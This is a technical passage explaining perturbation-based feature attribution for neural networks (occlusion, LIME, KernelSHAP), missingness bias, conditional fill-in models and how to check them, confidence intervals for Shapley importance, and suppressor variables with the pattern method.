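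The scores can still depend on how the program is written, even when the method covers every operation. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values. Under that rule, the 3 in 3 − 2 + 1 gets a relevance of 0.6 if the program adds 3 and −2 first, but 1.5 if it adds −2 and 1 first.

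## Attribution by removing or replacing features

Perturbation methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, which the layer-by-layer rules may not do. They also work on networks available only through a web service. However, they require running the network many more times, mostly on altered inputs that may look nothing like its training data.

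### Four steps and three choices

The user first picks the units to score, such as pixels, square patches of an image or columns of a table, and a rule for removing them. The user then runs the network on versions of the input with different units removed, and a formula turns the recorded outputs into one number for each unit.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods follow this procedure and that three choices define each of them: the removal rule, the output to explain and the way of summarising the changes. These are some of the best known:

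| Method | What replaces a removed unit | Output explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Score for this input | Remove one unit at a time |
| PredDiff | Values that are likely given the rest | Score for this input | Remove one unit at a time |
| RISE | Zeros | Score for this input | Average score when the unit is kept |
| LIME for images | A fixed colour, such as grey | Score for this input | Fit a linear model |
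| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples | Score for this input | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Values that are likely given the rest | Loss (error) on this input | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Loss over the whole data set | Remove one feature at a time |

The choice of output can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. If a shadow on a scan pushes a network towards a wrong diagnosis, the shadow gets a positive attribution for that diagnosis's score but a negative one for accuracy.

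Some removal rules don't fully remove the feature. Blurring a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. LIME's version for tables replaces a category with one drawn from the other categories. In a yes/no column, this always changes a yes to a no, so it measures the effect of flipping the answer rather than hiding it.

Any removal rule can be combined with any summary, and Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. They compared 30 combinations on 256 people, using a tree-based model that predicts income from 12 census features. Replacing features with fixed typical values, or with values drawn uniformly from their whole range, gave very different attributions from the other removal rules, which largely agreed with each other. Among the summaries, RISE's differed most from the rest. It doesn't subtract the average score obtained with the unit absent,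 so even a useless unit can get a high attribution.

### Occlusion and the leave-one-out score

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, covers one part of an image at a time. If N is the set of all units and v(S) is the network's score when only the units in S are present, the attribution of unit i is

ai = v(N) − v(N without i).

Computing leave-one-out scores takes one run of the network on the full input and one for each unit removed or replaced. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so occluding one patch at a time takes 197 runs. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels take 50 runs, and single pixels take 50,177.

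The patch size also affects the attribution. A small patch rarely hides a whole object, so the score may barely change wherever the patch is placed. A large patch can hide a whole face, but it combines the effect of hiding the face with that of hiding the background around it, and it adds a larger artificial block to the image.

The two-microphone network from the earlier sections, x1 − x2 at the input (3, 2), shows the effect of the removal rule:

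| Replacement | Output without x1 | Output without x2 | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| Expected value given the other feature | 0 | 1.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The scores in the first row add up to the full output of 1 because the network is linear and each feature has one fixed replacement.

In the second row, the expected output is 2 when x1 is missing and 1.5 when x2 is missing. The average output is 0, so complete attributions would add up to 1, but these add up to only 0.5. They fall short because the two microphones carry some of the same information. On its own, x1 adds 1.5 to the expected output, but only 1 when x2 is already known. The leave-one-out score is the smaller effect, while the Shapley value is the average of the two.

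### Redundant features

When features duplicate each other, the leave-one-out score can fail to show the importance of any of them. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least one of three smoke sensors fires, and all three are firing. The output is 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it doesn't, and removing a sensor means setting it to "not firing". Removing any single sensor leaves the output at 1, so each gets a score of 0, even though the three together cause the alarm.

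Images contain many such duplicates because most pixels resemble their neighbours. Using an approximation of conditional removal, Covert and colleagues found that removing a single pixel from a handwritten digit had a negligible effect on the loss, and the resulting map was mostly noise. They then removed pixels from 100 digits, starting with the highest scores, and averaged the loss as they did so. The average loss was 3.15 with Shapley values and 0.43 with leave-one-out scores. A higher loss means that more important pixels came first in the ranking.

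Grouping helps because it removes the duplicates together. The three sensors get a score of 1 as a group. For images, the usual groups are patches or superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. For tables, people can group columns that rise and fall together. But the user has to know which features duplicate each other, and the group's score doesn't show how to divide the credit among its features. Patches also fail when the duplicates are far apart, as when covering one of a dog's ears leaves the other in view.

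### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many units at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* For an image, LIME makes many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. It then looks for the numbers that best predict the output from the superpixels present. These are the constant b and the attributions a1, …, an that minimise

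Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − b − Σ ai ]² + penalty.

The outer sum runs over the sampled subsets S, and the inner sum runs over the units in S. The weight π(S) is larger for copies that are more like the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used π(S) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. The penalty allows at most K units to have a nonzero score.

The model runs once on each copy. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took around 10 minutes.

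Researchers have used LIME to find real faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the classifier was using words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

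Besides the removal rule, the method assumes that each unit has a separate effect and that these effects add up to roughly the network's output. The smoke alarm breaks this assumption because the first sensor has the whole effect and the others have none. The scores then depend on the weights. The table gives the best-fitting scores for the alarm when every subset is available, D is the number of sensors removed, and there is no penalty.

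| Weights in the fit | Score of each sensor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full input and single removals | 0 | 0 |
| LIME's kernel, σ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LIME's kernel, σ = 2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| LIME's kernel, σ = 4 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| All subsets equally | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.33 | 1 |

Every row uses the same network, input and removal rule. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to copies with many units missing, so it reproduces the leave-one-out score, including its failure to credit duplicated units. A wide kernel approaches the Banzhaf value, another game-theoretic way of dividing credit, which is the average output with the unit present minus the average output without it. No value of σ, including the default, is correct in general.

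The penalty also affects the scores. With K = 1, only one of the three identical sensors gets a nonzero score, and the random sample may determine which one. If there are too few copies, two runs on the same picture can also give different scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unfaithful if the network is highly nonlinear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs. This is a useful check on the linear assumption but not on the removal rule, because a linear model can perfectly fit a network's outputs for greyed-out pictures that make no sense. The check also doesn't help when the chosen units are the wrong kind. For example, no set of superpixels explains why a network labels sepia photographs "retro".

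### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's hand-picked weights with ones that make the fitted scores equal to the Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, has no penalty and uses the weights

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets with |S| units. With 10 units, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Small subsets show what a unit does almost alone, and large ones show what it adds when almost everything else is present.

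The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite and the fitted model must match the outputs for both sets exactly. This fixes b at v(∅), the output with every unit missing, and makes the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).

To see why the fit gives Shapley values, compare two units, i and j. In the best fit, ai − aj is a weighted average of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

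over all subsets T that contain neither unit. In other words, it is the average effect of having i in place of j. The Shapley kernel gives each possible size of T the same total weight in this average. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same average with the same weights. The two methods therefore agree on the difference between any two scores. Since they also agree on the total, they must agree on every score.

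With the microphones and conditional removal, the output is 1.5 when only x1 is present and 0 when only x2 is. Scores of (1.5, 0) would match both outputs exactly, but they add up to 1.5 instead of the required 1. Subtracting 0.25 from each score gives the best fit that adds up to 1. The result is (1.25, −0.25), the Shapley values from the earlier section.

KernelSHAP still fits a linear model to a network that may be far from linear, so its fit can be as rough as LIME's. Unlike LIME's, its scores have a definition that doesn't depend on a kernel width. They still depend on the removal rule, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds for any value function v, including one built from absurd inputs.

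### Sampling the subsets

An exact fit needs the output for every subset, and 20 units have more than a million subsets. One alternative is to draw random orders and add the features one at a time, so that each order gives one change in output per feature. KernelSHAP instead draws random subsets in proportion to their weights and fits the model to those. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) points out the advantage that every output helps to estimate all the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that, in tests on two decision trees, regression with a penalty gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over random orders.

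Evaluating one subset can take many runs of the network. If removal means averaging over 100 training examples, 2,000 subsets require 200,000 runs. A single reference would require only 2,000, but it would bring back the blind spots of fixed references.

The original KernelSHAP gave no guidance on how many subsets to draw and no margin of error. Covert and Lee (2020) addressed both in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They repeated the estimate for one census prediction 250 times and found that almost all the error came from random variation rather than consistent bias. For a closely related version of the method, they proved that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many subsets. They used this result to estimate the remaining uncertainty and to stop sampling when it was small enough.

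They also recommend pairing each sampled subset with its complement, the units it leaves out. In their experiments, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given accuracy.

Some software adds a penalty to KernelSHAP to keep the list of important features short, but the result is no longer an estimate of the Shapley values. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they estimate the values. This distinction helps in reading error bars, because using more samples reduces the estimation error but doesn't correct a poor removal rule. A score with a narrow error bar can therefore still be badly misleading.

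### Missingness bias in image networks

All these methods assume that the network responds to what is left of the input and not to the gaps. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs. They compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet because it needs a complete grid of pixels, but could drop them from the transformer's input, which is a set of patches treated as tokens.

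When patches of the image were blacked out, the ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was removed, its new predictions bore little relation to the original one. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

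They then ran LIME with eight replacement colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked patches under any two colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. The transformer's explanations were perfectly consistent, but only because its patches were removed rather than filled with a colour.

A better test of accuracy was to remove the top-ranked patches and count how often the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better than random ones or ones made for another network, because the black squares that replaced the patches did so much damage that their position hardly mattered. The transformer's own explanations worked best, those of a transformer of the same design that started from different random weights came second, and random ones had little effect.

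Retraining the ResNet with half the patches missing made its predictions much steadier. But an attribution for the retrained network explains that network, and the one already in use may rely on different features.

Later work shows that using a transformer doesn't always prevent this bias. Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan classifier was a vision transformer, and it missed a visible tumor when they blacked out other parts of the scan. They measured the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicted each class on complete and masked images, with a score of 0 meaning no shift. On one of their three collections of medical images, the score was 0.170 with black patches. Making the transformer ignore the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only to 0.150. On two sets of medical records, a tree-based model's built-in support for missing values increased the bias.

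Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits. It replaces z, the vector of logits for a masked image, with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b are chosen so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the complete image as often as possible. The bias from masking depends on how much of the image is missing, so they fit a separate correction for each level of masking. On the same image dataset, this reduced the figure to 0.009. With the correction applied to the brain-scan classifier, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked as important also preserved its confidence better when shown alone.

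A low figure doesn't prove good behaviour, though, because some shift between classes is legitimate. If the mask hides the tumor, "healthy" may be the most sensible answer. MCal also needs access to the logits, and it can overfit when there are many classes, because W has one entry for every pair of classes, or a million entries for the 1,000 classes commonly used for photographs.

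## Building and checking a model that fills in missing features

Conditional removal avoids unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with black squares, but it requires a model of how the features vary together. The training data rarely include enough examples that match the kept values exactly, so every such model relies on assumptions.

There are two ways to estimate a subset score v(S), the network's average output given the features in S. The first is to draw many sets of values for the missing features, run the network on each completed input and average the outputs. The second is to train another model to predict the network's output from the features in S alone. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares both approaches on tabular data.

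### Drawing missing values for a table

Independent sampling copies the missing values from random training rows. This is marginal removal, so it estimates the conditional average correctly only if the missing features are unrelated to the kept ones.

A Gaussian model assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. It needs only the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair. If K stands for the kept features and M for the missing ones, the expected missing values are

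μM + ΣMK ΣKK⁻¹ (xK − μK),

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. In the two-microphone example, x1 has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with x2. When x1 = 3, the expected x2 is 0 + (1/2) × 3 = 1.5, as in the earlier tables, and the model draws values around 1.5 with a variance of 0.5. This works well for straight-line relationships between bell-shaped columns. It can't represent curved relationships, it can produce impossible values such as a negative weight, and it doesn't accept categories unless someone first turns them into numbers.

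A Gaussian copula doesn't require each column to be normally distributed, so it can handle skewed columns such as income. It replaces each value with the normal value of the same rank, applies the Gaussian model, and converts the results back to the original scale. It still assumes that the dependence between features is equally strong at low and high values, so it can't represent two features that reach extreme lows together but are only loosely related when they are high.

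Nearest-neighbour methods take the missing values from the training rows most similar to the input on the kept features. The version that Olsen and colleagues tested gives closer rows more weight and uses only the closest rows that together account for most of the total weight, for instance 95%. The approach assumes there are enough similar rows. When many features are kept, almost every row is far away, so the user must either average over very few rows or accept dissimilar ones. Giving every row the same weight is equivalent to independent sampling.

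Conditional trees repeatedly split the training rows by their kept features, using a statistical test to choose each split. To fill in an input, the method finds the group the input falls into and copies the missing values from random rows in that group. It handles categorical features and assumes no particular distribution, but it treats all the rows in a group as interchangeable. It also needs a separate tree for each subset of kept features, so 14 features require 16,382 trees.

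A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an example into a short random code and rebuilds the example from it. The version with arbitrary conditioning, VAEAC, hides a random selection of features during training and learns to rebuild them from the rest, so one network can fill in any subset of missing features. It also handles categorical features. It needs enough data and training to learn how the features are related, and the amount of training varies widely. Olsen and colleagues used 200 passes through their simulated data but 40,000 through one of their real data sets.

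### Predicting the output directly

The regression approach trains a model to predict the network's output from only the features in S, using squared error as the loss. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions approach v(S).

This method runs the network only on real rows, so the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs doesn't matter. But it produces no filled-in examples to inspect. It also needs new regressions for each new network, whereas a model that draws missing values can serve every network trained on the same data.

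Separate regression trains one model for each subset. It assumes that the chosen type of model can express how the average output depends on the kept features, so a linear regression will usually fail if the network multiplies features together. Surrogate regression trains a single model for all subsets. Its input is the kept values, zeros in place of the hidden ones, and a list of which features are hidden, which distinguishes hidden values from real zeros. The full training set has a copy of every row for every subset, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16. Frye and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network on randomly chosen subsets.

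### Filling holes in images

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied a Gaussian model to images. Their method slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the picture. At each position, it draws 10 replacements for the window and compares their average class probability with the original. To keep the model small, they assume that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere. The model therefore fills in the window using only the border two pixels wide around it.

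Such a border may be enough to continue a patch of grass, but it isn't enough to work out that a dog's eye is missing. The second assumption fails for pictures with a fixed layout, such as passport photographs. Even so, in Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, conditional sampling concentrated the scores on the object, while marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Processing one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the classifier.

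*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an inpainting model, a generative network trained to fill holes in photographs. Its method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being kept. It repeatedly draws a random selection of pixels to keep, fills in the rest with the inpainter, and adjusts the probabilities to find the smallest region that preserves the classification. This takes about a minute per image and can find separate regions that matter together. For a photograph of a fish, the region included part of the net around it. The probabilities don't satisfy completeness.

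Chang and colleagues compared the inpainter with grey, blurred and noisy fillings. On 1,971 photographs, the highlighted regions had the smallest share of their area outside the object when FIDO used the inpainter. FIDO with the inpainter also needed the fewest pixels to lower the classifier's score in a deletion test, but the test filled the deleted pixels with the same inpainter. They acknowledge this advantage, and point out that FIDO with two simpler context-based fillings also beat the grey, blurred and noisy ones. When they drew boxes around the highlighted regions to locate objects, the boxes from the inpainter were wrong for 57.0% of the images, compared with 46.9% for a box that was always in the centre. They didn't expect small regions to match boxes drawn around whole objects, so this result is little evidence of whether the regions explain the classifier.

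In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added inpainters to three existing attribution methods. This made the altered images more plausible and the attributions less sensitive to the methods' settings.

An inpainter's biases can still affect the scores. If it fills a hole above a dog's body with another dog's head, the predicted class stays the same and the original head gets a low score. That score is correct for conditional removal if such a body almost always comes with such a head, but not if the inpainter generates dogs too often. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generative model limits the quality of their explanations.

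One precaution is to repeat the analysis with a different inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to compare how people and vision-language models describe them. The researchers then regenerated every altered scene with an inpainter of a different design, and the gap between people and models remained. They also warn that an inpainter may change the picture outside the hole. Pasting the original pixels back there prevents this.

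### Checking the fit without knowing the truth

Nobody knows the true subset scores for real data, but it is still possible to tell which of two estimates is closer to them. Frye and colleagues proposed measuring the mean squared gap between the network's output on complete examples and the estimated subset score. The examples should be held out from the fill-in model's training.

Let v be the true subset score and v̂ the estimate. Then

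f(x) − v̂ = [f(x) − v] + [v − v̂].

Squaring this and averaging over examples gives the average square of each bracket, plus twice the average of their product. The product averages to zero. To see why, consider all the examples that share the same kept values. Both v and v̂ depend only on those values, so v − v̂ is the same for the whole group. But f(x) − v averages to zero within the group, because v is the group's average output. Therefore

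E[(f − v̂)²] = E[(f − v)²] + E[(v − v̂)²].

The first term on the right is the variation in the output that the kept features can't predict, which is the same for every estimator. The second term is the estimator's own error, so a lower total means more accurate subset scores.

Suppose only x1 is kept in the microphone example. The network outputs the voice, and the best estimate of the voice from x1 alone is x1/2, which has a mean squared gap of 0.5. Independent sampling fills in x2 with values that average 0, so its estimate of the voice is x1. That estimate is off by the hum and has a mean squared gap of 1, half of which is error added by independent sampling. With real data, someone would see the totals of 0.5 and 1 but wouldn't know that 0.5 is the minimum.

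Olsen and colleagues point out that the criterion can therefore rank estimators but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures errors in the subset scores, and these errors may partly cancel in the Shapley values. In their simulations, however, estimators with a low mean squared gap also tended to have accurate Shapley values. Another weakness is that the usual version weights all subsets equally. With eight features, 182 of the 254 subsets keep three, four or five of them, so these sizes dominate the criterion, although every subset size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula.

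A second check, held-out likelihood, works for models that assign probabilities to the missing values, such as the Gaussian model and the copula. One fits the model on part of the data, then averages the log-probability the model gives to the actual missing values in the remaining rows. This average equals the true distribution's score minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model is exactly right. The check covers the whole distribution and doesn't involve the network, so one result applies to every network trained on the data. But errors in features that a particular network ignores also lower the score.

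A third check is to train a classifier to tell filled-in rows from real ones. If the fill-in model is correct and the choice of what to hide doesn't depend on the row, the two kinds of row have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The classifier must see the kept and filled-in values together. With independent sampling, each microphone's readings look normal separately, and the filled-in rows differ from real ones only because the readings are no longer related to each other. An accuracy near 50% may mean that the classifier is weak. With images, a strong classifier may succeed by detecting faint seams that don't affect the network being explained.

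Comparing the network's outputs on filled-in and real inputs avoids that last problem. Frye and colleagues did this for their outlier detector and found that with conditional removal, the outputs had much the same distribution as on real data, but with marginal removal they did not.

Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after inpainting than after grey, blurred or noisy filling, which suggests that inpainting does less damage. But an inpainter that always restored the object would also do very well on this check, even though it would hide the object's importance.

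### Simulations with known answers

Olsen and colleagues generated data for which they could compute the Shapley values almost exactly. Each data set had 1,000 training rows and eight normally distributed features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and weaker between features further apart. The outcomes ranged from simple weighted sums to sums of cosines and products. They fitted a predictive model to each data set, explained 250 new predictions, and measured the mean absolute error of the estimated Shapley values.

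The Gaussian model, the copula and a related distribution with more adjustable parameters were usually the most accurate. These data gave them an advantage by matching what the Gaussian model and the copula assume. On skewed data from a Burr distribution, the Gaussian model did worse, while a method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate and VAEAC was generally second. Similarly, linear regression was the best method for correlated features when the model being explained was a weighted sum, but it did poorly once that model included products.

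Among the methods that didn't assume the right distribution, conditional trees and VAEAC generally did best at low and moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. Projection pursuit regression was a strong choice at a correlation of 0.9. It adds up flexible curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. Independent sampling was accurate for unrelated features but often the worst method at 0.9. The comparison somewhat favoured the regressions, because the researchers tuned most of them but not the methods that draw missing values.

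In one set-up, explaining 250 predictions with the Gaussian model took 37 minutes, almost all of it for running the model being explained nearly 16 million times. Projection pursuit regression took 100 seconds, nearly all for training, and then produced all 250 explanations in under half a second. The two neural-network surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours.

Olsen and colleagues recommend independent sampling when the features are almost unrelated, and a Gaussian or similar model when its assumptions roughly hold. Otherwise, they suggest VAEAC, conditional trees, or separate regressions of the same type as the model being explained, such as random forests to explain a random forest. When there are too many features for separate regressions to be feasible, they suggest VAEAC, a surrogate, or grouping the features.

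### Real tables and TabPFN

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, added TabPFN to the comparison. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of examples with known answers, it predicts the answers for new rows without further training, which makes it practical to run a separate regression for each subset with a large neural network.

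On one of the harder simulations with normally distributed features, the Gaussian-type methods still did best, but TabPFN was the best of the regressions. The next table gives the mean squared gap for real data, where lower is better. A dash means no result.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Census income, 14 features | Time for wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
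| Independent sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 | 4 h 1 min |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – | 2 h 33 min |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – | 4 h 8 min |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – | 4 h 54 min |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – | 1 h 3 min |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 | 6 h 10 min |
| Projection pursuit, separate | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 | 25 min |
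| Random forest, separate | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 | 9 h 21 min |
| Boosted trees, separate | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 | 1 h 42 min |
| Neural network, surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 23 h 57 min |
| TabPFN 2.5, separate | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 | 29 min |

The abalone features are shell measurements and weights with an average correlation of 0.89, and ignoring these correlations causes large errors. Apart from sampling error, the unavoidable part of the gap can't be larger than the lowest score. So at least 7.5 of independent sampling's score of 8.679 comes from the method itself. By the same reasoning, the Gaussian model's own error is at least 0.2.

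TabPFN had the lowest gap on abalone and, narrowly, on diabetes. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the model being explained consists of decision trees. That description fits the census data but not wine, where TabPFN's gap was nearly twice that of the random forest. The version in the table was trained partly on real tables. The default version, trained only on synthetic tables, scored 0.145 on wine, no better than independent sampling. So a strong general-purpose predictor isn't necessarily a good estimator of subset scores.

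TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On the census data it took about three days, compared with 35 days for boosted trees. A version that makes one pass instead of averaging eight took 11 hours and got the same score to three decimal places. But TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors, so the times aren't directly comparable.

TabPFN can also handle missing values itself, which would remove the need for a separate run on each subset, but this worked badly. On abalone, the default version had a gap of 6.5 when the researchers marked features as missing, compared with 1.14 when they used separate regressions. They suspect that few of the synthetic training tables had whole columns missing.

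### Confidence intervals

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's overall importance across a data set. This importance is based on the unavoidable gap from the criterion above, E[(f − v)²], which usually shrinks when a feature is added to the kept ones. A feature's importance is the average reduction in the gap over all orders of adding the features.

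The procedure fits a Gaussian copula on two thirds of the rows, uses it to estimate importance on the remaining third, and rotates the thirds until it has covered every row. For each subset, it draws 20 sets of missing values. Averaging only 20 outputs leaves some noise in v̂, and squaring the gap turns that noise into an upward bias. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two sets of ten, computes the gap from each and multiplies the two gaps. The noise in the two sets is independent, so it cancels on average. The 95% interval is the mean over the rows plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

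Gnasso tested the intervals on simulated data with 500 rows. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true importance of two related features. The target is 0.95.

| Relationship between the two features | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Normal, correlation 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Normal, correlation 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Closely linked mainly at low values | 0.80 | 0.88 |

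The first three rows use data that match the Gaussian copula, which favors the method, but the intervals still fail when the features are near-duplicates. More data make this worse. In a further test at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for the first feature fell from 0.76 with 500 rows of data to 0.46 with 2,000. The calculated standard error halved, as it should with four times the data, but the estimates varied almost as much as before. Gnasso recommends scoring near-duplicates as a group or estimating the spread by bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data.

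The last row of the table shows the effect of a wrong fill-in model. Gnasso also proves that the resulting error in a feature's importance is at most a constant times the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dependence and the best approximation the fill-in model can express. This supports choosing models by held-out likelihood, but the bound is loose. If the output lies between −1 and 1, no feature's importance can exceed 1, yet the bound is above 1 even for a close fit with a divergence of 0.01.

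Gnasso applied the method to concrete strength data and found that all eight features were statistically significant, with age, cement and water the most important. The fill-in model was again a Gaussian copula. If the copula fits these data poorly, the intervals are centred on the importance it implies instead of the true importance.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) provides similar intervals for marginal removal, which doesn't require estimating a conditional distribution. Both methods describe averages over many predictions. An interval for one loan applicant's conditional attribution is harder to obtain, because few training rows resemble that applicant. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) uses bootstrap methods to estimate the error from evaluating only some of the subsets, but this doesn't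 include the error of the fill-in model. Refitting the fill-in model on resampled training rows would show how much an applicant's attribution depends on which rows were used, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong assumption shared by every refitted model.

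## Features the network uses although they carry no information about the target

Even with an exact fill-in model, conditional removal can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that carries no information about the target. In the two-microphone example, x1 = s + d, x2 = d and the network computes x1 − x2. At the input (3, 2), conditional removal with the true distribution gives the hum microphone an attribution of −0.25, although the hum carries no information about the voice.

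Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. On its own, x2 does not help predict the voice, but using it with x1 removes all the remaining error. The term dates from the 1940s, and Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that definitions of it partly contradict each other.

Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather in photographs, where a network can use the background to estimate a scene's brightness and correct for it. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a network that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region but also needs a noise measurement from an unaffected region.

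A suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. If the second microphone recorded the hum at a tenth of the volume the first did, the network would have to compute x1 − 10·x2 to cancel the hum. The second microphone would then have ten times the weight of the first, just because its recording is quieter.

### From weights to patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and a different group of colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models, now known as the pattern method. The weights describe how to compute the output from the features. The pattern method instead asks how each feature varies with the output f, and fits

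xj = aj × f + remainder.

The best-fitting slope is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the output's variance:

aj = Cov(xj, f) / Var(f).

For a linear network with weights w, the covariances are Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights are (1, −1), so

- Cov(x1, f) = 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1,
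- Cov(x2, f) = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.

The output is the voice, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It stays (1, 0) if the second microphone is ten times quieter, because the larger weight and the smaller covariances cancel.

A pattern is the same for every input, so it is not an attribution. It can also assign nonzero values to features the network ignores. A third microphone that picked up the voice would have a pattern value of 1 even if its weight were 0. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so the method doesn't carry over directly to non-linear networks.

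### Guessing which part of the input is signal

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues connected patterns to the layer-wise decomposition rules. They split each input into a signal, which produces the output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. A feature's attribution is its weight times its part of the signal. In deep Taylor decomposition, the root point serves as the distractor, so choosing a rule amounts to guessing which part of the input is signal.

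The table applies three guesses to the two microphones at (3, 2).

| What the rule takes as signal | Signal | Root point | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input (0 rule) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| The part along the weights (w² rule) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The part along the pattern | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

All three attributions add up to the output of 1, and so would infinitely many other guesses. The third root point, (2, 2), is the reference from the first section that stood for the same hum with no voice. This time it comes from the covariances instead of being chosen by hand.

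Kindermans and colleagues compare guesses by subtracting the estimated signal from the input and checking how well a weighted sum of the remainder can predict the output. If the guess is right, the remainder cannot predict the output at all. Both entries of the remainder equal 0.5s + d under the w² rule, which has a 0.45 correlation with the voice, and d under the pattern, which has a correlation of 0. Requiring zero correlation and assuming that the signal is proportional to the output gives the same formula as the pattern method.

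A ReLU complicates this, because the weights have to cancel the distractor only when the unit is active, and the distractor may differ when the unit is inactive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore learn two patterns for each unit, one from inputs that give a positive sum and one from the rest, though each is still a linear estimate.
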